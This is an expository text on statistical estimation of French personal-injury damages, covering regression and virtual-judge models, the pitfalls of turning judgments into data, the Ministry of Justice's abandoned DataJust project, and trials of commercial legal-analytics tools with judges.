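The simplest way to estimate an award is to average the awards in similar cases. Suppose five past victims with suffering rated 4 out of 7 received €9,000, €11,000, €12,000, €14,000 and €24,000. The average is €14,000 and the median €12,000. If the person who received €24,000 had waited hours for rescuers to cut open the car, the median would probably be the better guide for the cyclist. The average is a good estimate only if the cases are alike in everything that affects the award or their differences cancel out, which may well not be true of five cases.

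Regression uses dissimilar cases too, by fitting weights to features of the injury and the victim. For lasting disability it might arrive at this formula:

value of one point = 3,160 + 44 × disability rate − 38 × age

The cyclist's point value is then 3,160 + 1,012 − 1,710 = €2,462, and the estimated award is 23 times that, or €56,626. The method can produce this estimate even if no past victim was 45 with a 23% disability. *L'indemnisation du Déficit fonctionnel permanent au prisme de la jurimétrie* (Quézel-Ambrunaz, 2021) uses statistical methods to offer benchmarks for this head of damage.

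Using all the cases requires a stronger assumption about how the features affect the award. This formula takes €38 off each point for every extra year of age, however serious the disability. In the Mornet table, the value of a point falls between ages 35 and 45 by about €19 a year for the slightest disabilities and €94 a year for those of 86% to 90%. A developer can add terms to allow for this difference, but each extra term needs more data. A regression also assumes that the omitted features do not affect the award or are unrelated to the included ones. If it includes the victim's sex, it will carry forward the lower awards that several studies have found for women.

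*Comment le numérique transforme le droit et la justice* (Godefroy, Lebaron and Lévy-Vehel, 2019) explains how to build a virtual judge model. Lévy-Vehel, who wrote that part, was president of Case Law Analytics. The developers first choose a narrow type of dispute. Specialist lawyers then list the facts and legal points that judges rely on, consciously or not. Finally, the developers fit a set of models to past decisions so that the models' answers, taken together, vary as much as real rulings do.

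For the cyclist's suffering, 100 virtual judges might return ten sums below €9,000, eighty between €9,000 and €19,000, and ten above €19,000. This spread is more useful to an insurer than an average of €14,000 because it gives some idea of how high the award could be. Godefroy and colleagues also argue that a judge is less likely to copy a range than a single figure, since a range needs interpretation.

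The method assumes that the chosen criteria cover the main influences on the award and that future rulings will vary as past ones did. Lévy-Vehel makes the stronger claim that if the Paris court of appeal decided 100 files with the same criteria, its decisions would be exactly the machine's 100 results. Nobody can check this, because the court will never have 100 such files. A realistic test is to check calibration across many different cases, where about 80% of actual awards should fall within the middle 80% of the tool's results for each case.

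As Lévy-Vehel acknowledges, some of the spread in awards comes from differences between cases that the criteria do not capture. A wide range therefore does not prove that judges are inconsistent.

### Turning judgments into data

All three methods need a reliable record of what past judges thought each loss was worth, but the sum awarded at the end of a judgment often differs from that valuation.

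Suppose a claimant claims €15,000 for one head of damage. The judge thinks the loss is worth €18,000 but may not award more than the claimant asked for, so the figure drops to €15,000. The claimant was partly at fault, so the judge takes off 25%, leaving €11,250. A database that records €11,250 as the value of the loss understates the judge's valuation by 37.5%. Adding the reduction back gives €15,000, which is still €3,000 below that valuation.

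The offer matters as well, because the judge may not go below what the other side accepts. Had the judge put the loss at €6,000, the award before the reduction would have been €10,000. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier mention judges who find that a head of damage is not properly made out and award the amount of the offer anyway. If V is the judge's valuation, C the claim, O the offer and f the share taken off for fault, the award in this example is

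award = (1 − f) × min(C, max(O, V)).

When the award before any reduction equals the claim, the data show only that the judge valued the loss at that amount or more. Statisticians call this censoring. Their methods for handling it require the claim and the offer for each head of damage, which judgments do not always state. The developer also has to know whether the claim was for the full loss or for the final payment. If a claimant asks for €15,000 after any reduction, the judge might value the loss at €18,000, deduct 25% and award €13,500.

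If a database records only what claimants receive from the person responsible, social security benefits can completely hide a reduction in that person's liability. In one of the Mornet guideline's examples, a widow loses €859,624 in future income and receives a pension worth €485,000, so she gets the remaining €374,624 from the person responsible. If the court halves that person's liability, the total debt falls to €429,812, but the widow has priority over the social security fund and still gets €374,624. The fund receives the other €55,188.

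Some awards cover only part of a loss. A patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may have lost a 40% chance of recovery, so an injury worth €50,000 leads to an award of €20,000. Several people may also share liability. DataJust was the French state's attempt at a damages estimator. Its staff entered by hand the full sum the victim would have received without shared liability or a lost chance, according to *DataJust* (2022), a presentation by the Ministry of Justice's Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau. They also recorded sums before benefits were deducted. Both choices were sensible, but they require someone to read the judgment.

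The form of payment can also cause errors. A court can award a severely disabled victim a yearly payment instead of a lump sum, and the Mornet guideline recommends this for long-term care so that the money does not run out. Another calculation in the guideline converts the widow's €859,624 into €20,057 a year for life. If software records the yearly figure as the whole award, it will understate the award by a factor of about 43.

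Appeals further split the record of an award between two decisions. A victim may appeal only over lost earnings, so the appeal decision covers one head of damage out of ten. For the others, the court of appeal may uphold the first judgment without repeating the sums. First-instance judgments are more complete, but they do not show whether anyone appealed or how the appeal ended. Matching the two takes years, because the appeal has to finish first. Appeal courts also often award the same amount as the first judge whatever the parties ask for, so even a full appeal decision may not value the damage afresh.

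Published judgments sometimes omit facts that determine the size of the award. The public versions leave out dates of birth, and the consolidation date may be missing too. Without these dates, a reader can't tell whether the cyclist with a 23% disability was 50 or 51, a difference of €9,315 under the Mornet table. Judges also refer to the expert's report without repeating its contents, and the report is not public. The ministry's staff found judgments that omitted the expert's rating for a head of damage. A model can learn little from an award of €12,000 for suffering without knowing whether the expert rated the suffering 3 or 5.

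Awards of zero also need care. A claimant may get nothing for a lost hobby because the judge did not believe in the loss, or because the claim came too late for the judge to consider it, and only the first reason bears on the value of the loss.

Some heads of damage appear in few judgments, such as loss of education, which mostly affects young victims. Others are not on the Dintilhac list, such as the distress of patients whose doctor did not warn them of a risk that then materialised. The categories may also change. A special issue of the Gazette du Palais (2026), a legal journal, includes a proposal for a new list of victims' losses. If courts adopted a new list, developers would have to map two decades of awards onto it.

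Most cases do not end in an available judgment. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier report uncertain estimates that 90% to 95% of personal injury claims settle. Serious injuries are more likely to go to court, and courts award more than insurers pay in settlements. A model fitted to judgments may therefore overestimate the likely payment for a small claim. Insurers must publish data on road accident settlements, but the public file covers only some heads of damage and omits the victim's exact age.

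### How quickly similar cases run out

Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier question whether anyone could find regularities in the awards for a 35-year-old divorced nurse with three children who has suffered a head injury in a cycling accident. They raise this doubt even though they estimate that French appeal courts decided about 4,000 personal injury cases in three years.

Suppose one in ten of those cases involves a head injury, which leaves 400. If one victim in six is in their thirties, 67 remain. If one in fifteen of those works in nursing or a similar job, about four remain, and if one in six of those has three children, there is probably not one left. These shares are invented, but more realistic ones would not change the result much. Matching the divorce and the severity of the injury would narrow the search further.

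Ten times as many judgments would leave about seven matching cases. If awards in such cases had a standard deviation of €12,000, the 95% margin of error on their average would be about €11,000 either way. The user can get a larger sample by no longer matching on job or children, but the average may then be misleading if those factors affected the award. Godefroy and colleagues warn that more data can also make estimates worse if much of it is wrong or irrelevant.

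The argument is a little too pessimistic, because a court values each of the nurse's losses separately. Her job greatly affects her lost earnings, but the court can calculate these from her payslips and an annuity table without comparing her with other nurses. Her children affect the cost of help at home. Her award for suffering depends mostly on the injury and its treatment, so the 400 people with head injuries may be a reasonable comparison. An estimator that predicts each head of damage separately therefore needs far fewer exact matches than one that predicts the total. It still needs enough past awards for the personal losses, which are the heads for which judges follow the guidelines most closely.

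### Models that rediscover the guideline

The regression formula for lasting disability put the cyclist's award at €56,626, which is €69 less than the Mornet guideline. The two amounts are close because the formula's weights come from the Mornet table. At a disability rate of 23%, the formula is also within about 1% of the table for victims aged 35 and 55. If judges followed the table closely, fitting a formula to thousands of their awards would produce a similar one.

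Such a model would predict awards well, but a lawyer could get almost all the same information from the guideline for free. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier question whether an algorithm that merely reproduces the guidelines is needed. A damages model should therefore be compared with what a competent person would predict using the guideline, since beating only the median award achieves little.

The circularity also makes a guideline look better supported than it is. Mornet's sums are supposed to reflect what courts of appeal award. If judges use them, later awards will agree with the guideline, and so will a model fitted to those awards, but that agreement would not be independent evidence that the sums are right. The point values in the 2024 edition date from 2020, so a model trained on recent awards could reproduce old values as if they were current practice.

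The table almost certainly contains a misprint. For victims aged 31 to 40 with a disability of 46% to 50%, it gives €3,150 a point, but the surrounding figures suggest €4,150. Under the printed figures, a 35-year-old with a 48% disability would get €151,200, less than the €174,825 for one with a 45% disability. A careful judge would notice the error, but a model fitted to the awards of judges who missed it would reproduce it, and nothing in the awards alone would show that it was an error.

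The 2016 study, however, did not find a clear link between Mornet and awards for lasting disability, and the guidelines were harder to trace in studies of first-instance judgments. A model could be useful where courts regularly depart from the published sums, for example if courts in one region award more for suffering. But to find those departures, developers have to include the guideline in the analysis from the start and compare the awards with it.

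### Sums fixed by rules

A country can avoid much of this by making the scale binding, as Spain's Law 35/2015 does for road traffic injuries. A doctor gives each lasting injury a number of points, and a table converts the points and the victim's age into an amount of compensation. When there are several injuries, their scores are combined with the formula M + (100 − M) × m / 100, where M is the higher score and m the lower, so injuries of 20 and 10 points count as 28, not 30. Other tables cover financial losses. A program for these calculations needs the rules and the victim's details, but no past judgments.

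France has a simpler binding scale for minor workplace injuries. The social insurance fund, Assurance Maladie, pays €2,295.79 to a worker of any age with a lasting incapacity of 5%, under its table for incapacities of 1% to 9% (*Indemnité en capital*, 2026). The Mornet guideline would give a 45-year-old with a 5% disability €7,900 for the disability alone, but the comparison is rough because the workplace scheme pays a flat rate and covers different losses.

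With a binding scale, two people who agree on the medical rating should arrive at the same sum, and either can check the calculation line by line. They may still go to court over the rating, fault or lost income. A scale also gives the judge less room to compensate a victim for an unusual loss, which is the main French objection to scales. If the legislature sets the sums too low, they stay too low for everyone until it changes them.

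The two approaches can look very similar. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 2345* (2024), a government proposal on workplace injuries, would have multiplied a worker's points of incapacity by a percentage of a point value that depended on age. The Mornet guideline calculates damages for lasting disability in nearly the same way. But under the amendment, ministers would have set the percentage and the point values by order, so victims who thought them too low would have known who was responsible.

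## DataJust, the French state's attempt at a damages estimator

DataJust grew out of a plan to reform French liability law. In March 2017 the Ministry of Justice published a bill that aimed, among other things, to make compensation for injured people more consistent. The Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, the ministry's civil law department, explained in December 2020 that compensation varied with the cause of the injury, the type of court, and whether the victim sued or settled. Article 1271 of the bill called for an official guideline on compensation for non-financial losses, such as suffering. The government would revise the guideline every three years as average awards changed.

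The bill was still waiting for a parliamentary debate in 2020 and later stalled, but the ministry started on the guideline anyway. It gave the job to a team of "entrepreneurs d'intérêt général", digital specialists whom the government recruits for short projects inside ministries. Soulier Avocats, a law firm, quotes the team as hoping that the tool would let victims compare an insurer's offer with what courts award, give lawyers reliable figures for advising clients, and help judges find closely matching cases more easily. In a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the ministry listed DataJust among the AI experiments it was running with Etalab, the government's open data office.

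### The decree of 27 March 2020

Judgments about injuries contain medical histories, salaries and sometimes criminal convictions, so the ministry needed legal authority to process them in bulk. It got this from a decree that the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, signed on 27 March 2020, ten days into France's first Covid lockdown. The text appeared two days later in the government's official gazette, the Journal officiel, as *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (2020). It allowed the ministry to process the data for two years in order to develop an algorithm that would serve to:

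- evaluate past and future public policy on civil and administrative liability;
- draw up an indicative compensation guideline for personal injury;
- inform the parties and help them estimate what a victim could claim, so that more of them settle;
- inform judges who have to rule on such claims.

One algorithm was supposed to do all four jobs, although they have rather different requirements. A table of typical awards would be enough for a guideline but of limited help to a victim with an unusual injury. Evaluating liability policy would require information about the many victims who never go to court.

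DataJust was meant to help victims estimate what a court would award, which is predictive justice in the ordinary sense of the term. The ministry denied that it was building predictive justice, but its objection was mostly to the name. In its December 2020 paper, the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau described the tool as a way to inform victims more openly by giving them an indicative range of court awards for each head of damage.

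The data came from appeal rulings on personal injury given between 1 January 2017 and 31 December 2019. The Cour de cassation supplied the civil rulings from JuriCA, its database of civil appeal decisions. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, supplied the administrative rulings from its own database, Ariane. Both courts had to remove the parties' names first.

A great deal of personal information remained. The decree listed dates of birth, sex, place of residence and family ties to the victim. It also covered injuries (including sexual harm), medical history, occupation, earnings, pension rights, medical experts' opinions and fees, criminal convictions, civil faults and decision numbers. The names of people other than the parties, which would include judges, lawyers and experts, could also remain. The ministry later explained that the courts' software might not remove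 all of these names. The decree banned using the names alone to pick out a particular category of people.

Only individually designated officials in the ministry's IT department and its law of obligations office could see the data. They had to erase it once they had finished the algorithm, and no later than the end of March 2022, two years after the decree's publication. The people in the judgments could ask to see or correct their data, but they could not object to its use, and the ministry did not have to tell them about it. The stated reasons were the public interest in making the law accessible and the disproportionate effort of contacting everyone.

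The decree covered only the software's development. To release a finished tool, the ministry would have needed another decree and a new opinion from the data protection authority, the CNIL.

### Six lawyers and a data scientist

According to a June 2022 presentation by the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, staff first sorted the decisions by the cause of the injury to exclude those with their own compensation scheme, such as asbestos cases. Python scripts then cleaned each decision, divided it into the account of the dispute, the reasons and the final order, and did an initial search for the relevant facts and sums.

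Six lawyers checked and corrected the results in a program called DataJMiner. The corrected decisions served as training examples for machine learning, which was supposed to improve the next round of extraction. The team also had a data scientist, a project leader, and help with statistics and web development.

For every head of damage, the software had to find the sums the victim claimed, the other side offered and the court awarded, along with the court's reasons. Suppose a ruling says that a cyclist seeks €20,000 for suffering, that the insurer offers €9,000 and that €14,000 is fair. A script can easily find the three sums, but it also has to identify that they all concern suffering and which one is the award, though several paragraphs about lost earnings may separate them. With about 20 heads of damage for the injured person alone, one judgment could contain around 60 such figures, not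 counting the facts about the victim and the injury.

The ministry planned to offer the results through the government website Justice.fr as a guideline, a search engine and charts of typical awards. By June 2022 the team had explored ways of displaying the results, but the public never received a tool. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier believe that the team had largely finished the extraction, but doubt that it went much beyond analysing the decisions. They think the ministry probably never decided exactly what the tool would be.

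The ministry has not disclosed how many decisions it used. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier estimate that it used 3,000 to 4,000 from the civil courts and 300 to 400 from the administrative courts. Their estimate is consistent with the ministry's remark in its presentation that a limited number of decisions were available.

If the figure of 4,000 decisions is about right, the corpus was a tiny part of the courts' work. The civil appeal courts gave 196,261 decisions in 2022, so at that rate 4,000 would be about 0.7% of three years' output. The corpus was also small enough to read by hand, since six lawyers sharing 4,400 decisions over two years would each have had to read fewer than two per working day. Automation would have saved work mainly later, when the guideline needed updating with new awards, and the project looked weakest there. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier note that the decisions still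 needed human analysis despite the software, so the ministry would have had to keep a dedicated team for as long as the tool existed.

### The objections and the ministry's answers

Lawyers and judges reacted within days. On 3 April 2020 the Conseil national des barreaux, the national bar council, passed a motion on the decree, and the Syndicat de la magistrature, a judges' and prosecutors' union, wrote to the minister. The French AI news site ActuIA reported that Sophie Ferry, who chaired the bar council's innovation committee, did not oppose the project in principle but complained that it lacked guarantees for people's rights and that the ministry had not involved the bar.

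Associations of people harmed by medicines made the same complaint about consultation, and asked why the ministry had published a non-urgent decree during a health crisis. Senator Jean-Pierre Sueur put their questions to the minister. In the Sénat's *Publication du décret n° 2020-356 portant création du traitement « DataJust »* (2020), the ministry replied that the date depended only on when the Conseil d'État had examined the text, and that it had talked widely about the project since its launch. It promised a consultation on the second decree, but this offer was of limited value because the ministry would already have chosen the data, the categories and the method by then.

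#### Individual assessment

Critics objected most strongly that DataJust would in practice become a compensation scale. Sueur cited a 2014 ruling in which the Cour de cassation held that an award must match the victim's loss and may not be a flat rate. Members of the national association of victims' lawyers wrote of the "spectre" of the scale. Aude Luquet, a member of parliament, passed on lawyers' fears that judges would stop considering each victim's history and circumstances.

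In *Création de l'algorithme DataJust*, the ministry gave Luquet practically the same answer as it gave Sueur. It said the guideline would be purely indicative, compensation would still cover the whole loss, and judges would remain independent. It added that lawyers, insurers and judges already used several unofficial guidelines, and that the state would simply be providing an official, free and reliable one.

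The ministry was right that judges already consult the Mornet guideline. Nobody can check that guideline's method, and a table with a documented method seems unlikely to threaten individual assessment more than it does. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier, who otherwise criticize the project, find the idea of a single transparent guideline reasonable for this reason.

Official status could change how people use a damages figure. A judge who would freely depart from a colleague's guideline may feel obliged to explain a departure from the ministry's. An insurer could tell an unrepresented victim that a court would award no more than the official range. The state also has an interest in the figures, since administrative courts regularly order public bodies to pay damages. Calling the figures "indicative" settles their legal status but does not rule out these practical effects, which nobody could measure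 without a working tool.

#### A guideline without a statute

Under the 2017 bill, parliament would have authorised the guideline and limited it to non-financial losses. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier see DataJust as bringing that reform forward by decree. They point out that the government could have adopted such a guideline without new legislation.

The ministry answered that the decree created no guideline and only permitted two years of software development to find out whether one was feasible. That was correct, but the next stage would have been another decree, which also would not have required a vote in parliament.

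The ministry's promises were also narrower than the decree. The ministry told Sueur and Luquet that the guideline would cover non-financial losses such as suffering and disfigurement. The decree referred to personal injury in general and allowed the team to collect data on medical costs, lost earnings and pension rights. Some of that data could help explain awards for suffering, but collecting it also left room for a much broader guideline.

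#### Criminal courts and settlements

The corpus left out decisions by the criminal courts, which in France can compensate victims as well as punish offenders. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier report that these courts handle a significant proportion of personal injury claims. The victim of an assault or a drunk driver may well get damages there, so the omission probably affected some types of injury more than others. The ministry did not address the omission in its answers to Sueur and Luquet. The most likely reason for it is that JuriCA holds only decisions from the appeal courts' civil chambers.

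The data also lacked settlements, even though one purpose of the tool was to encourage them. Under article 1 of the decree, the algorithm was to record the valuations proposed in settlement procedures. But article 2 limited the data to appeal rulings, so the team could capture a proposal only if the parties had failed to settle and a judge had mentioned it.

Court rulings were still the right source for showing victims what they could obtain in court, the aim the ministry stressed in its answers.

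#### Personal data

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, asked the Conseil d'État to annul the decree. Its lawyer, Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, argued in *Mémoire complémentaire* (2021) that the decree's purposes were too vague for data protection law, which requires specific and explicit purposes. The decree contained no specification for the algorithm and required no report on it. One of the purposes, "evaluations of public policy", could mean almost anything, and the CNIL had already asked the ministry to clarify it.

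Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh also objected to the amount of data. He saw no obvious reason why an algorithm for valuing injuries needed medical experts' fees, and the CNIL had questioned the relevance of civil faults. He was particularly worried about the decision number, because someone could use it to find the original judgment, which named the parties.

The ministry replied that it had to process all the categories to find out which were useful, and that it would then delete or disguise the rest before building the final tool. In Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2021), *Mémoire en réplique*, the group treated this as an admission that the ministry was knowingly collecting data it might not need.

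A developer often cannot tell which facts influence awards without testing them. But the law limits personal data to what is necessary, and if needing to find out were enough, an experiment could justify almost any request for data. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh suggested that the ministry should have worked out what it needed on a very small set of data, or with people's consent. A small pilot would have been sensible, but requiring consent for the main corpus would have done more damage than the group acknowledged. If one victim in five had agreed, some 4,000 decisions would have shrunk to 800, and those might not have been typical.

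Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh also made a weaker argument for the group, that the Dintilhac list already led to the same result without using personal data. The list contains no sums, so a victim cannot use it to judge whether €9,000 is a fair offer for suffering.

The group later added that the two courts had built their databases so that judges could look up individual cases, and that feeding them into an algorithm was incompatible with that purpose. It also argued, among other procedural points, that the published decree might differ from the draft the Conseil d'État had approved. The ministry insisted that the two were identical and cited a record of the examination on 12 March 2020, but according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh it never attached that record.

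### The ruling of 30 December 2021

The Conseil d'État, which both advises the government on draft decrees and judges disputes, had an unusual number of roles in DataJust. It examined the draft decree before publication, then supplied part of the data, and its judicial division later heard the challenges.

The case lasted for most of the project. The judges asked the ministry for further explanations, which it filed with its defence on 7 December 2021. They held a public hearing on 17 December and dismissed the challenges, including La Quadrature du Net's, on 30 December, when the decree had about three months left to run.

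According to Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier, opponents argued that the corpus broke the data protection rule that personal data must be accurate, because it included appeal rulings that the Cour de cassation might later overturn. The judges rejected this argument, which confuses two kinds of accuracy. An overturned ruling is still a true record of what the court of appeal awarded, although it may be a bad example for a model to learn from. A careful developer would probably want to mark such cases, whether or not the law required it.

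The ruling established that the ministry could lawfully carry out the experiment, but it could not settle whether the software worked or whether an official guideline was a good idea.

### Why the ministry stopped

According to a report in the magazine Acteurs publics, relayed by ActuIA, the ministry decided on 13 January 2022 to abandon DataJust, two weeks after winning in court. The ministry had not confirmed this at the time. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier date the end to March 2022, when the two-year authorisation expired without an extension. Both dates could be right, since the ministry could have decided in January and let the authorisation lapse in March.

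The best evidence of its reasons is the June 2022 presentation, in which the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau drew its own conclusions:

- automation had limits, and the work still needed a great deal of human supervision;
- each decision contained a very large number of details to extract, while the number of decisions was limited;
- existing techniques could not guarantee that the results would be entirely reliable.

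The department added that the ministry had learned a lot about methods and technology. All these reasons are technical and fit what researchers had found when they tried to extract awards from judgments.

They are also incomplete, because the ministry did not say how often the software attached a sum to the wrong head of damage, or how far its estimates were from actual awards. "Entirely reliable" is a very high standard, which the guidelines judges already use do not meet either. If the software got one sum in fifty wrong, lawyers could have corrected the errors and published a useful table, whereas stopping was plainly right if it got one in five wrong.

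Another reason, according to Acteurs publics as relayed by ActuIA, was that the ministry would have needed too many resources to reach an indisputable level of performance, particularly for studying and preventing bias. This is plausible, since the ministry's working group on bias had not started work when it was announced in late 2020. But the conclusions of the June 2022 presentation do not mention bias, so the claim rests on Acteurs publics' reporting.

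ActuIA also mentions that the database was skewed because it left out first-instance decisions. That may have made the tool less useful, but it does not explain the timing well, because the decree had restricted the corpus to appeal rulings from the start.

Other explanations are inferences. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier suggest that the ministry had been too optimistic about finding regularities in such varied judgments. They also mention the hostility of the professions and a wider retreat by the state, with the liability reform at a standstill. The standstill probably mattered, since it removed the main reason for an official guideline, but nobody has produced a document showing that the ministry stopped because of it or because of the protests.

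The ministry published no evaluation, and members of parliament could not get details either. In *Justice prédictive DataJust* (Hetzel, 2022), the deputy Patrick Hetzel asked why the experiment had ended and how much money and staff time it had used. He had also heard that the ministry wanted to keep the data instead of deleting it, as the decree required. In March 2022, Degois asked about results and resources in *Avancée du développement de DataJust* (Degois, 2022), and how the state would make the data useful if the project failed.

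Both questions lapsed unanswered on 21 June 2022, when the parliamentary term ended. By coincidence, the ministry's civil law department gave its presentation the same day, at a lunch for specialists in personal injury law. The slides remain the fullest official account of how the project ended, but they do not include its cost or any information about what happened to the data.

### What French institutions did next

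The courts continued to use AI for narrower tasks. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier describe two systems that the Cour de cassation runs successfully. One removes identifying details from judgments before publication, with almost no human involvement, because the lower courts produce too many decisions for staff to edit by hand. The other directs new appeals to the right chamber. The court has three civil chambers, a commercial chamber, a social chamber (for employment disputes) and a criminal chamber, and the choice depends on the legal question as well as the facts. For example, an appeal about an injured worker might raise a question of employment law, insurance or civil liability.

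Both tasks are much easier to check than an estimate of damages. If the software sends an insurance appeal to the social chamber, the judges there will notice and pass it on. If it leaves a name in a judgment, a reader can see it, although by then the harm may be done. But nobody can tell just by looking at an estimate of €14,000 for suffering that it should have been €11,000. Even the eventual award does not show whether the estimate was right, because another court might have awarded a different sum on the same file.

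In April 2025 the Cour de cassation published a report on its use of AI, with criteria for choosing which applications to adopt. In its own AI strategy report that year, the Ministry of Justice declined to pursue predictive justice. This ruled out, at least for the time being, a successor to the official estimator the ministry had tried to build five years earlier.

Private companies are under no such restraint. The open data programme now gives them new rulings from the same appeal courts, but not those made before publication began. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier are surprised that the state neither certifies the companies' products nor checks their quality, and they doubt that every seller will be as scrupulous about the methodological problems as the ministry was. A company could face every difficulty that stopped DataJust and still sell its estimates, and without an official evaluation,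 its customers have no public error rate by which to judge them.

A second public attempt would be more promising if courts recorded the figures themselves. Six lawyers spent much of the short DataJust project extracting figures from judgments, though the judges already had those figures when they wrote them. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier see some hope in Portalis, the ministry's project to replace the software used in civil cases, which could give judgments a more standard structure. If judges' software stored the claim, the offer and the award for each head of damage as they wrote the decision, nobody would have to extract them from the text later.

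## What tests of the tools with judges and in the laboratory found

The Ministry of Justice abandoned DataJust before it had a tool to give to judges, but French judges have tried commercial products. They tried Predictice's software in 2017 and JurisData Analytics on two other occasions. A national testing laboratory also set out to assess JurisData Analytics and its rival LegalMetrics.

Only a handful of judges took part in the trials, and nobody measured whether their decisions improved. The trials are more useful as evidence of how judges work and why most of them barely used software they had agreed to try.

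### Rennes and Douai, 2017

In late 2016 Predictice won a public prize for an application that calculated compensation, such as awards for unfair dismissal. Volunteer judges at the Rennes and Douai courts of appeal tested the company's software in spring 2017, with the ministry's support. The trial lasted about three months and covered only civil cases.

That autumn Senator Jérôme Durain asked for the results. The ministry's reply appeared on 28 December in the Sénat's *Expérimentation de la justice prédictive* (2017). The ministry acknowledged that the approach was modern but said the software needed considerable improvement. In its view, the software currently offered no added value to judges, because they already had very good tools for analysing the case law of the Cour de cassation and the courts of appeal.

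The ministry gave the Sénat no figures on how many judges took part, how often they used the software or how far its estimates were from real awards. Its verdict therefore concerned how useful the software was to judges, who could have found even accurate estimates unhelpful. The ministry's reply also didn't cover lawyers, although Durain had mentioned that lawyers and judges had received the software very differently. About fifteen local law firms were testing it around the same time. A lawyer who has to give a client a rough figure quickly may well find such a tool more useful than an appeal judge who has specialised in dismissals for years.

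Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), in *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, give a fuller account of the trial in one of the two courts. They interviewed four judges, half of those taking part there, and spoke twice to the company's project leader. They think these four were probably the more involved half, so the other participants may have used the software even less. They refer to the company by a pseudonym, "PréviCompute", and the ministry did not name it either.

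The launch meeting went badly. One judge greeted the project leader as "the nightmare". The courts' computers were so old that many of the judges saw only a degraded version of the program, and judges visiting from other courts could not connect to the wifi. The project leader had expected the judges to compare notes, as the company's usual clients in law firms and insurance companies did. Instead, each judge used the software alone, which is how they normally prepare a case.

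### What the judges already had

The ministry's remark about existing tools referred to legal databases. Licoppe and Dumoulin found that judges also had simpler aids, including several they had made themselves.

For simple, repetitive cases, the judges used judgment templates and filled in the details. For personal injury, they had the Mornet guideline. For unfair dismissal, the employment chamber of the court of appeal had a spreadsheet that calculated an award from the employee's age and length of service. One judge had built it, and others had revised it to make their decisions reasonably consistent.

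That spreadsheet was a strong competitor to Predictice's software. To value the dismissed warehouse supervisor's claim, a judge in this chamber could type in two numbers and see roughly what colleagues would award. The software drew on far more decisions, but the judge had to search them and work out which were relevant. The spreadsheet also came from people whose judgment the user knew.

The judges disagreed about how openly to share these aids. One wanted to give the spreadsheet to lawyers so that they could make more realistic claims. Some colleagues in the region refused because it would look as though the court had already made up its mind. The presidents of some appeal courts had raised a similar objection to publishing the injury guideline around 2008 to 2010.

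All four judges tried Predictice's software a few times and then lost interest. They complained that it returned too many irrelevant decisions and did not let them search properly by the criteria they wanted. They saw some promise in it, because a working version would let them search many more precedents in more detail. The complaints concern an early version of one product, so they are a poor guide to what Predictice sells now.

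The judges did enjoy one use of the tool, which was comparing past decisions with the average. Several looked up their own, and one looked up a colleague's, then nudged the colleague and said, in effect, "I told you that you were below." All four mentioned this use in their interviews. This may be the trial's most promising finding, because a judge who learns of an unusual habit can think about it calmly, with no case waiting. But Licoppe and Dumoulin did not follow the judges' later awards, so nobody knows whether the comparison changed any of them.

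### An unfinished laboratory test

Hyde and colleagues planned a more systematic evaluation in a project that ran from December 2020 to September 2024. The publishers LexisNexis and Lexbase took part as partners, LexisNexis with its tool JurisData Analytics and Lexbase with LegalMetrics. The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), a public body that tests and certifies industrial products, was to find out whether the two tools were ready for certification.

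The decisions in JurisData Analytics were annotated by hand, so users could search by precise criteria, such as the length of a marriage and each spouse's income. LegalMetrics annotated decisions automatically, and its users started from a broad theme and narrowed it down step by step. It could also list all the decisions involving a particular company, sorted by theme and date. Both tools let users open the decisions behind a statistic, which is a valuable safeguard because a lawyer who reads them may notice that some are irrelevant to the case.

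The laboratory counted a part of a tool as AI only if it used machine learning. It found one such part in JurisData Analytics, for sorting decisions by theme. It found four in LegalMetrics, for sorting decisions, dividing each text into sections, removing names, and linking successive decisions in the same dispute.

In 2022 the laboratory and the publishers listed what could go wrong with these parts. With guidance from the laboratory, the publishers scored each risk from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 4 for frequency. A failure to remove someone's name, for example, scored 4 for severity and 1 for frequency. Another risk was that the tool would miss recent decisions, so that a lawyer would rely on an outdated picture of the case law. The scores are informed opinions, and nobody had tested them.

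In the second stage, the laboratory was supposed to compare the software's labels for a set of decisions with correct labels assigned by people. It wanted the set to include rare but serious cases, because software that mislabeled all 20 decisions on an unusual kind of claim could still be 98% accurate on a set of 1,000. Its rule of thumb was about 100 examples for each value of any factor that might affect the results, a demanding requirement in law.

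The laboratory tests never took place. The laboratory met each publisher in June 2023 to agree on what to test. LexisNexis then found no more time for the project. Lexbase attended one more meeting, online, in December 2023, but the laboratory did not get the information it needed from that meeting, and Lexbase stopped answering the laboratory's messages. The laboratory wrote provisional test plans based on its own assumptions, but it measured no error rates and never saw the publishers' internal results.

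Hyde and colleagues still conclude that certification looks well within reach, mainly because the publishers' staff seemed to have the necessary scientific expertise. But they concede that, without the missing information, it is hard to say whether either product could be certified. This concession is much better supported, because the project had already found that the technical teams did not know existing AI standards and that some members had dismissed compliance as something lawyers dream up.

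The laboratory planned to check the AI components, which for JurisData Analytics initially meant the sorting of decisions by theme. Even a complete test would not have shown how well the product indicates what the next court will award, which is the most important question, because it could sort every decision perfectly and still give a poor idea of future awards.

### When tools disagree with each other

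Another test is to give several products the same problem. At a seminar in Lyon in December 2018, Kirat and Sweeney presented a comparison of predictive justice applications on awards for unfair dismissal between 2012 and 2016. Hyde and colleagues cite it to make the point that tools offering similar services can return different results.

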